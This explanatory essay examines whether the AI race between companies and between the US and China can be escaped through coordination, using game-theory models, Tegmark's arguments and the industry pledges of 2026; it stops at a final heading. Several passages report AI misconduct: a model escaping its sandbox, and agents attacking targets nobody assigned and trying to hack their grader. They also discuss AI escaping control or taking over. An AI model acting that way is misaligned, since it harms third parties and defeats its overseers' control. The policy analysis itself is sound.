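# Can the AI race be escaped through coordination, or is it inevitable?

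## The Moloch argument: how competition can trap AI developers

In an AI race, each developer tries to build more capable systems before its rivals do. "The AI race" usually means either the race between companies, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind near the front, or the race between the United States and China. The companies compete for customers, investment and talent, and the countries compete for military and political power, among other things. In both races, rivals can get ahead while a developer spends time on testing and safety research. A developer may therefore want everyone to slow down but see no way to do it alone.

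People disagree about whether AI developers could slow down together. The physicist Max Tegmark calls the AI race suicidal and believes people can stop it, while many officials and executives call it unavoidable. In September 2026, the heads of several leading companies supported a slower pace. Knowingly or not, they are all arguing about a problem in game theory. The most popular account of that problem is an essay that mentions AI only towards its end.

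### Alexander's essay

In 2014 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published "Meditations on Moloch". According to legend, the Carthaginians sacrificed their children to the god Moloch in exchange for victory in war. Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" uses the name for whatever fills modern civilisation with prisons and smokestacks, and Alexander uses it for the force that seems to keep a system going when everyone inside hates it. He does not believe in a literal demon, but he says that picturing the system as a person makes it easier to notice that nobody is running it.

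In his account, a multipolar trap drives it. Several parties compete for a goal and get a chance to do better at it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, while those who refuse fall behind or disappear. Once everyone has taken it, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they have lost what they sacrificed.

One of his examples concerns a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. If all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every owner runs one, each earns $700. Then one owner, Steve, switches his filter off. He saves $300, loses only $1 to his own waste, and earns $999, while his neighbours drop to $699. The neighbours notice and switch theirs off too, until everyone is back at zero. A voluntary pact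 does not solve this, because each owner earns the most by staying out while the others keep to it.

In another example, a few rats land on an island full of food and spend their leisure making art. Each pair has a dozen young, and within a few generations the population reaches the island's limit of ten thousand, after which some rats in every generation must starve. One sect gives up art to spend more time foraging. Slightly fewer of its members die, so its share of the population grows until no rat makes art. A sect that limits itself to two offspring per pair is outnumbered by the descendants of the others and disappears. Selection produced this outcome without any rat having to choose it. The AI case involves both deliberate choice and selection. A company may decide to cut corners, as Steve did, or it may refuse and lose its place to a company that never had such scruples.

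Alexander lists four restraints that have kept competition from destroying everything else people value. The first is excess resources, as when a dead whale sinks to the sea floor and the creatures there feast for a while without fighting. The second is physical limits, since a slaveholder who denies his slaves food and sleep gets less work out of them. The third is what he calls utility maximisation. Firms must please customers and politicians must please voters, so winning partly coincides with giving people what they want. The fourth is coordination, which he reduces to agreements plus some means of enforcing them. A government supplies both, as does a group of students who shun cheats.

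He expects technology to weaken all four. Machines do not need sleep. Digital minds that could copy themselves would soon use up any surplus. When robots do every job better and cheaper, firms no longer need human workers, and people without wages can buy little. Better communication may help coordination, but coordination works only while the coordinators hold most of the force. A superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) would hold more than everyone else combined.

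His own solution is to build a superintelligence that shares human values and is so far ahead that it can permanently suppress harmful competition. This is awkward advice for people already in an AI race, because anyone who believes the first superintelligence will determine the future has a strong reason to build it first.

### The trap as a game

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual way to make the argument precise. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both show restraint than if they both defect. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

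| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B restrains, developer A gets a payoff of 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. A promise to restrain doesn't change this, because each developer still gains by breaking it. An enforceable penalty of more than 1 for racing makes restraint the better choice whatever the other developer does.

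The argument depends on how the four outcomes are ranked, and that ranking can be challenged. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the payoffs implied by the view that a country should race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work), and finds a prisoner's dilemma. It then rejects those payoffs, arguing that racing brings catastrophic risks, that its benefits may be smaller than supporters think, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If, for these reasons, racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, restraint becomes the best reply to restraint (3 against 2), while racing remains the best reply to racing (1 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game. It is much easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because neither side has to be forced to hold back, as long as each believes the other will.

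### Racing to the precipice

The table treats safety as all or nothing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams that decide how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose safety *s*, the project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for all. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

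Consider *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that shaves a sliver off its safety raises its chance of winning by that sliver divided by µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against this, it would now run a slightly greater risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero when µ is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set to 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

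| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a larger µ, which makes skill count for more than corner-cutting. More teams generally raise it. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. A later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also suggests that more competitors raise the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it as showing that splitting the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

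Ignorance is always safest in the table, because a leader who knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. Whether private or open information is more dangerous depends on enmity, and in the lower half of the table open information is less dangerous.

### When firms can watch and respond

In that model, each team chooses once and cannot respond to the others' choices. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop this restriction, and the result about information reverses. Two firms continuously adjust their speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed intermediate speed *g*. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster occurs, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and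 shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

The outcome depends on the hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to race from the safety line. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the profit growth that both firms forgo by holding to the speed of safety research, no equilibrium of the basic game keeps them at that speed for good. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, the growth a firm forgoes by slowing down while its rival does not, a leader will slow down for a while even if its rival does not, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, the firms may either race or pace themselves, and each course is stable if both expect it. In one worked example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9. A leader that tries to slow down against a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. That small difference is enough to keep both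 firms racing, even though both would be better off pacing.

The middle region is therefore an assurance game, sustained by the threat that cheating will set off a race. That threat depends on firms knowing what their rivals are doing. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until deployment, a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before the other can respond, and at intermediate hazards pacing collapses once the delay passes a certain length. Knowledge of a rival, which was a temptation in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, is also a means of enforcement here. Armstrong and colleagues partly anticipated this, noting in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of trust. If *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is right that racing encourages secrecy, a race tends to remove the information firms need to end it.

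Trust matters separately from information. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, models two firms that cannot restart once they stop. Each suspects that the other may be the kind of firm that never stops. If trust is too low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational and each would stop if the other did. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms can either stop at once or race to disaster.

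Models of rivalry between states reach more sharply different conclusions. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, and the paper argues that states will strip away safeguards if they see coming second as infinitely bad. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives states a choice between a complete pause and a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. I think the conclusions differ because the modellers made different assumptions about how bad losing is compared with disaster, which is also what hawks and doves disagree about.

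### Boeree's version

Liv Boeree, a former poker champion who hosts the podcast *Win-Win*, brought the argument about AI to a wide audience. On the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, she described Moloch as short-term incentives that leave the whole system worse off when every competitor follows them, and gave the military arms race as the classic case. Her 2023 TED talk, "The Dark Side of Competition in AI", starts with photo filters that distort people's view of their own bodies and news outlets that sensationalise to keep up with each other. She argues that AI companies face the same pressure to give up safety for capability.

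Boeree thinks the trap can be escaped. Past treaties show that rivals can coordinate, and she wants company leaders to compete on safety, turning the contest into a race to the top. Her example of a first step is Anthropic's scaling policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. One researcher in AI alignment and game theory, replying to her post about the talk, approved of nearly all of it but doubted this part. A leader who refuses to play may simply lose the job, so what matters is how much a leader would lose by refusing. The objection is a good one, and Alexander makes the same point with a factory owner who would like to pay higher wages but would go bankrupt if he did. Trust between willing leaders is enough to escape an assurance game, but not a prisoner's dilemma, where someone has to change the payoffs first.

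### Is the trap as common as it looks?

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply from 2015, argues that Alexander's pessimism depends on assuming people are completely selfish, and that much of it goes away if they are only 95 per cent selfish. Taken literally, that figure is too optimistic. In the table above, a player who gave the other's payoff 5 per cent as much weight as their own would value mutual restraint at 3.15 and racing alone at 4, so they would race. The weight would have to exceed a third for them to prefer restraint. On the lake, Steve gains $299 by doing $999 of damage to his neighbours, so he would have to care roughly 30 per cent as much about them as about himself to forgo the gain. An AI disaster might have billions of victims, so even a little concern for strangers could persuade a developer to hold back, but only if the developer thinks the disaster likely.

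Nintil's arguments about repetition and contracts are stronger. Most real dilemmas recur, and people who will meet again have a reason to cooperate. If a single act of racing in the table led to racing in every later round, two selfish players would still hold back as long as each valued the next round at least a third as much as the present one. The fish farmers could also sign a contract that binds only if all of them sign, and let a court fine anyone who switches off a filter. Both remedies can work, but they fit AI imperfectly. Repetition fails if one round can end the game, through either a disaster or a decisive victory. The contract needs a court to enforce it, which two American companies have but the American and Chinese governments do not. Nintil's reply also sets aside bad superintelligence as an unsolved hard case, so its argument is weaker for the AI race than for the fish farmers.

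The economist Robin Hanson questions whether competition is the problem. He has described a scenario in which emulated human minds copy and edit themselves in an all-out contest, which Alexander considers a nightmare and Hanson does not. In Hanson's view, competition produced human beings and their values, and a world authority strong enough to end it might stagnate because no rival would expose its mistakes. This is a serious objection to Alexander's single all-powerful gardener. It is a weaker objection to a narrow agreement on AI safety, because competition corrects mistakes only when someone survives to learn from them.

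Alexander later also disputed the idea that the race has a finishing line. In "Most Technologies Aren't Races" (2023), he points out that some inventors grew rich from electricity and the car, but no country came to rule the world by being first, and every developed country now has both. If AI resembles those technologies, a lead of a year or two is not worth much risk. It would be decisive only if AI improved itself so fast that the leader could never be caught, and in that case whether the system is safe matters at least as much as who builds it. This weakens the case for racing China, but it does less to weaken companies' incentive to race each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an edge in this year's profits is enough to keep companies racing even though nobody ever wins.

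## Is the race inevitable? Tegmark's case and the replies to it

Two American companies could ask their government for a rule that binds them both, but whenever someone proposes such a rule, someone else brings up China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes the argument he keeps hearing, which is that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. Max Tegmark denies that America has to wait for China, and he doubts that China is bound to race.

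### The case for inevitability

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes the arrival of powerful AI as given. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". If somebody is going to build the technology, the remaining question is who will build it.

In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed what he calls the entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology under Atoms for Peace. Eventually, even hostile governments would do better to accept the offer than to compete. Anthropic still hopes that democracies will have a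 commanding lead by 2028, which it presents as a way to avoid a neck-and-neck race with the Chinese Communist Party.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more military version of the case in "Situational Awareness" (2024). He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and argued that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American coalition's technology was against Iraq in 1991. He also values the lead for safety, because a country two years ahead can spend some of that time making its systems safe, which a country two months ahead can't do. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this, since its leader cuts corners only when a rival is close. But China can see the plan too, which gives it a good reason to speed up.

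In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace, President Trump gave a shorter version of the argument: "Whoever wins AI, wins." *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also quotes him as saying that robots will not take over the world. Vice President Vance was less dismissive. He accepted that AI carries risks but thought that companies begging for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (*OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, ABC News, 2026).

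David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned in June that overregulation could hand America's lead to China (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September he told companies frightened by their own unreleased models to go ahead and slow down, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". So Sacks thinks a company can choose to slow down even though the country is in a race it must not lose. He may be underrating how much a company would lose by slowing down alone, which was enough to keep both firms racing in Fudenberg and Koh's example.

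These people mean different things when they say the race is inevitable. Amodei means that the technology will come, while Trump means that America should want to win, which is a choice. Tegmark complains that people who worry about AI safety often conflate the two, arguing that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company or country should build it. A few people would welcome what the others fear. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has asked why the smartest beings shouldn't become powerful, and some "effective accelerationists" treat faster progress as good in itself.

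### Tegmark's argument

Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, replied to Amodei in 2024. He agrees with Amodei and Aschenbrenner that AGI may come soon and that a machine smarter than people could take over. But he disputes that the winner of the race would stay in control of what it built.

Tegmark's argument starts from the state of safety research. He says most work on "alignment" trains language models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, code and other tools, and in 2024 he thought research on controlling such hybrid systems had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He argues that a company has no reason to keep a working plan secret, because if it loses the race, it is better off if the winner's AGI is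 under control.

Tegmark calls the AGI race a "suicide race" because, if nobody can control AGI, both sides lose as soon as either finishes. In an ordinary arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser. When a commission advising the US Congress proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, Tegmark (2024) added in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* that racing makes the technical problem of control harder to solve, because it leaves no time to work on it and rewards whoever hands more decisions to the machine.

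The next part of the argument, and the most original, is about self-interest. Neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party wants to lose power to a machine built in its own country, so each has its own reason to stop its companies from building one. When a reader asked Tegmark whether he would support the entente strategy if China refused to cooperate, he replied that it was a mistake to think either country would hold back only because of an agreement. He said each would do so for its own sake, and the two would then have a shared interest in making everyone else do the same.

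Tegmark wants each country to regulate AI as it regulates drugs and aircraft, with companies required to prove that their systems are safe. He notes that a jet engine's risk of failure must be below 0.0001 per cent per hour, and a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown below 0.0001 per cent per year. No AI company can offer a comparable figure for AGI, so under his rules none could release such a system, or even develop one of the most dangerous kinds.

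Tegmark thinks this would mean giving up little, because most of what people want from AI doesn't require AGI. His alternative is Tool AI, which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. It includes systems that discover drugs, drive cars, design batteries and teach children. He also counts today's military AI, since generals don't want to lose control of their weapons. He would wait another couple of decades for a safe AGI if it takes that long.

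Tegmark cites human cloning as evidence that restraint can hold. Scientists could have pursued it for fame and money, but governments and the profession stopped them. China enforced a similar limit in 2019, when a court sent He Jiankui to prison for editing the genes of human embryos. This refutes the claim that people always build whatever they can. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because cloning people gives a country no military advantage, so other countries don't fear falling behind.

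In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The statement is narrower than Tegmark's own proposal, since it covers superintelligence but not AGI, and it leaves open who would enforce the ban.

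### Adding disaster to the payoff table

Suppose the players in the earlier payoff table are now states, and if either or both race, there is a probability *q* of a disaster worth −10 to each. The first row below repeats the earlier table's numbers. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show which of Tegmark's claims depend on which assumptions.

A state that races alone gets 4 with probability 1 − *q* and −10 with probability *q*, or 4 − 14*q* on average. This beats the 3 from mutual restraint only if *q* is below 1/14, about 7 per cent. If its rival is already racing, a state averages 1 − 11*q* by joining in and −10*q* by holding back, so joining is better by 1 − *q*. The table shows one state's average payoff from each choice.

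| Risk of disaster | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain against a racer | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **5% with one racer or two** | 3 | 3.3 | −0.5 | 0.45 |
| **20% with one racer or two** | 3 | 1.2 | −2 | −1.2 |
| **20% with one racer, 40% with two** | 3 | 1.2 | −2 | −3.4 |

At a 5 per cent risk, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, it is an assurance game, in which neither state wants to start the race but each would join if the other did. Restraint is the best choice whatever the other side does only in the last row, where a second racer adds so much danger that a state does better to stay out and come second. If one racer creates a 20 per cent risk, this happens once a second racer would raise the risk above about 27 per cent.

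Tegmark's claim that each state would hold back on its own therefore requires that the risk of disaster be high and that a second racer increase that risk appreciably. The second condition is plausible, because either project could cause a disaster and each pushes the other to move faster. But the bleakest version of the suicide race undermines Tegmark's claim, because if one racer is certain to destroy everyone, another state loses nothing by joining.

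The table also shows how much depends on what leaders believe, since one government's optimism can be enough to make both race. Suppose one government puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 20 per cent, and neither thinks a second racer changes the risk. The first government races. The second would have kept to mutual restraint, but now its best reply is to race as well.

Governments and experts disagree by more than that. Interviewed by 张 (2026) for *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("Miailhe: If AI Has a 20% Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?"), Nicolas Miailhe of the group AI Safety Connect cited a figure of 20 per cent, which he attributed to Hinton, Bengio and others. He added that if even one party refuses to be bound, the others have little reason to slow down alone, as the third row of the table implies. Trump appears to put the risk of a takeover near zero, though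 many of his voters don't. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a September poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Tegmark blames leaders' doubts on an industry campaign like those for tobacco and leaded petrol. Even if he is right about the cause, those doubts will still affect what leaders do.

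### Control, tools and fear of the rival

Amodei and Aschenbrenner think that people may learn to control AGI in time, as did several readers of Tegmark's essay. Some of these readers answered his challenge with plans, such as training a system on examples of human values before it becomes powerful, or making an AI agent check its likely actions against a set of principles. Tegmark answered that these plans came with no estimate of how often they would fail. The readers replied that nobody can prove a general intelligence safe the way engineers rate an engine, and that several imperfect safeguards together might be good enough. Tegmark is right that a plan is not a safety case. But his argument depends on AGI being very likely to escape control, and the lack of a proof that it won't escape does not show that it probably will. On the illustrative payoffs, though, the objection works only for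 someone who thinks the risk is very low, because even someone who puts it at 10 per cent should still hold back if the rival will.

A subtler objection is that a government might race to build a dangerous system without intending to release it. It could want to study the system in a sealed laboratory to learn what its rivals might soon have. Warning such a government about the danger could make it spend more, unless the warning also convinces it that the system would escape.

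Readers also found the definition of Tool AI too convenient. If a tool is by definition controllable, then "build only tools" means "build only safe AI", and the hard question is which systems qualify. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins clearly qualifies. A general assistant that writes software, uses a computer and works unsupervised for a day may or may not qualify, and it can help its owner build something that isn't a tool. Tegmark accepts that his standards would ban fully unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones. This rule is coherent, but it forbids some of the products that companies most want to sell, so the economic sacrifice is larger than he suggests.

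The most damaging objection is that each state may fear its rival's victory. Tegmark compares AGI with the loss of all human power, but an American official may compare it with permanent domination by the Chinese Communist Party, and a Chinese official may fear permanent domination by the United States. In the last row of the table, restraint was best even against a rival that races, but that assumed being left behind is worth 0. If it is worth less than −1.75, a state does better to race too, so a defeat less than a fifth as bad as the disaster can be enough to make it join. Even then, at a 20 per cent risk, neither state gains by starting a race unless victory is worth more than 6.25, over twice as much as peace.

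This is why it matters so much whether an AI lead would be decisive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that losing AI to China would mean it was all over. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real but that specialists in nuclear security find it hard to believe in a "decisive strategic advantage". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is in, how long it has to last, and how a country with a slightly better model would defeat one with more factories and engineers. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make factories and armies irrelevant, it is hard to see why the United States should expect to keep control of it. That is an awkward question for supporters of the entente strategy,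 which requires AI that can settle world politics but still obeys them.

### Is China racing to AGI?

China's biggest recent AI policy, "AI+", aims to put AI into manufacturing, scientific research and many other fields. Sheehan says that Americans read every new result as a sign of whether AGI is near, and that China's political leaders have not been drawn to the idea in the same way. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans imagine software rapidly improving itself. She suggests that each country's vision reflects its resources, since China is strong in robotics and short of advanced chips.

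The Chinese companies are more ambitious than the official policy. In comments leaked from an investor meeting in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he was devoted to building AGI. Moonshot has the same goal. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and suggests that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. People who expect AI to stop at roughly human level have less reason to fear losing control of it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that the Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and hope to borrow American solutions to alignment and security. If so, their pace depends partly on that of the American leaders, and a slowdown in America would slow China somewhat too.

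Beijing's statements are mixed. In September 2026 it issued a third version of its AI safety framework, which names loss of control as a risk. The same month it dismissed the American executives' calls for a slowdown as fear-mongering (Wilkins, 2026, *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"*). In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance"), an essay signed Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion, and that this could threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

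Qing Yuan insists in the essay that AI must always remain under human control, which is good evidence for Tegmark's claim that the party would not want to lose control to a machine. But the essay gives little reason to think China will slow down. Qing Yuan never proposes that, blames unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and suggests building trust through joint work on safer subjects such as disaster relief and public health. An essay in a party journal also may not signal a change of policy. In September, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down but that the two had plenty to discuss.

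Some Chinese companies are racing to AGI, and the Chinese state wants to lead in AI, but this evidence doesn't show that the state has committed everything to reaching AGI first. "China won't slow down" is a guess about how Beijing would respond to an offer, and an American government that takes it as fact will never make one.

### Talking a race into existence

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers then at Cambridge, argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if no race is under way, because it encourages governments to see each other as enemies, makes careful discussion harder and can set off the race it describes. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a precedent. American politicians insisted that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built more of its own before it learned that it had been ahead all along.

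Whether the argument applies to AI depends on which game the race resembles. Race talk makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, since both sides would race anyway, but it can decide the outcome of an assurance game. In the third row of the table, where the risk is 20 per cent however many states race, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is at least a 31 per cent chance that its rival will too. If it comes to see defeat as being as bad as the disaster, that chance has to be at least 83 per cent. Politicians lower the public's trust in the rival when they say that China will never stop, and they raise the amount of trust required when they say that losing means the end of freedom. A critic in Current Affairs has accused Amodei of something similar, a "shockingly simplistic" picture of good democracies against bad autocracies.

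Officials who call the AI race inevitable affect how likely it is. The Chinese government hears them too, and has to decide how far it can trust a country whose president says that whoever wins AI wins. The race would not end if officials stopped talking about it. Companies would still compete for money, and a government would be foolish to ignore a real Chinese push for AGI.

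## Slowing down together: coordination among AI companies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. No leading lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

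Amodei still thinks the letter came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right about the research, but governments could have used six months to write rules and train inspectors without needing a dangerous model.

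The companies preferred promises that delayed them less. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test models before release. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The companies set the thresholds themselves, and nobody had the power to fine a company that crossed one.

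Anthropic and OpenAI have both retreated from safety commitments in the way the prisoner's dilemma predicts. In the scaling policy that Boeree praised, Anthropic made one of the firmest promises, which was to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

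### The race to the top

Amodei and his co-founders started Anthropic on the theory that competition could also improve safety, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that a company publishes its safety methods so that others can copy them, and its good practices attract talented people. When recruits say that a practice drew them to Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

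In the first payoff table, a reward of more than 1 for restraint would work as well as a penalty of that size for racing. Recruits and customers could provide that reward. There is some evidence that companies copy each other. Within about eight months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published similar frameworks. But writing a framework takes little effort, while slowing down gives rivals time to overtake, so the reward for slowing down would have to be much larger.

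Amodei concedes that the strategy has "a real tension", because a leading company has more power to raise its rivals' standards but also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic draws its rivals into both the race to the top on safety and the race to build more capable AI. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate. He also notes that Amodei says the method works, though less well, for a company that isn't in front. If so, the race to the top is a weaker reason for Anthropic to lead than it first appears.

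### From the July statement to the November essay

By the summer of 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

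John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge is most useful if the race is an assurance game. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists critics' complaints, including regulatory capture, naivety about China, and asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. The last complaint does not account for the trap the employees were describing. It is fairer when directed at the executives who signed, since they could have slowed their own companies at least a little.

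Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

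He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

By that night, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips they all use, had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier. The endorsements made it easier for each company to believe that the others would hold back, but they required no sacrifice. Musk's is particularly weak evidence that he would hold back, given what he did after signing the 2023 letter. Sacks then dared the companies to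 slow down without waiting for the government.

On 29 September the White House offered them something milder. Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed on four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment
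- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were accepting responsibility. The same day, OpenAI unveiled a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent.

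In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better versions of itself without human guidance), and pacing the frontier. He also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November until at least January.

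### Evaluators and speed limits

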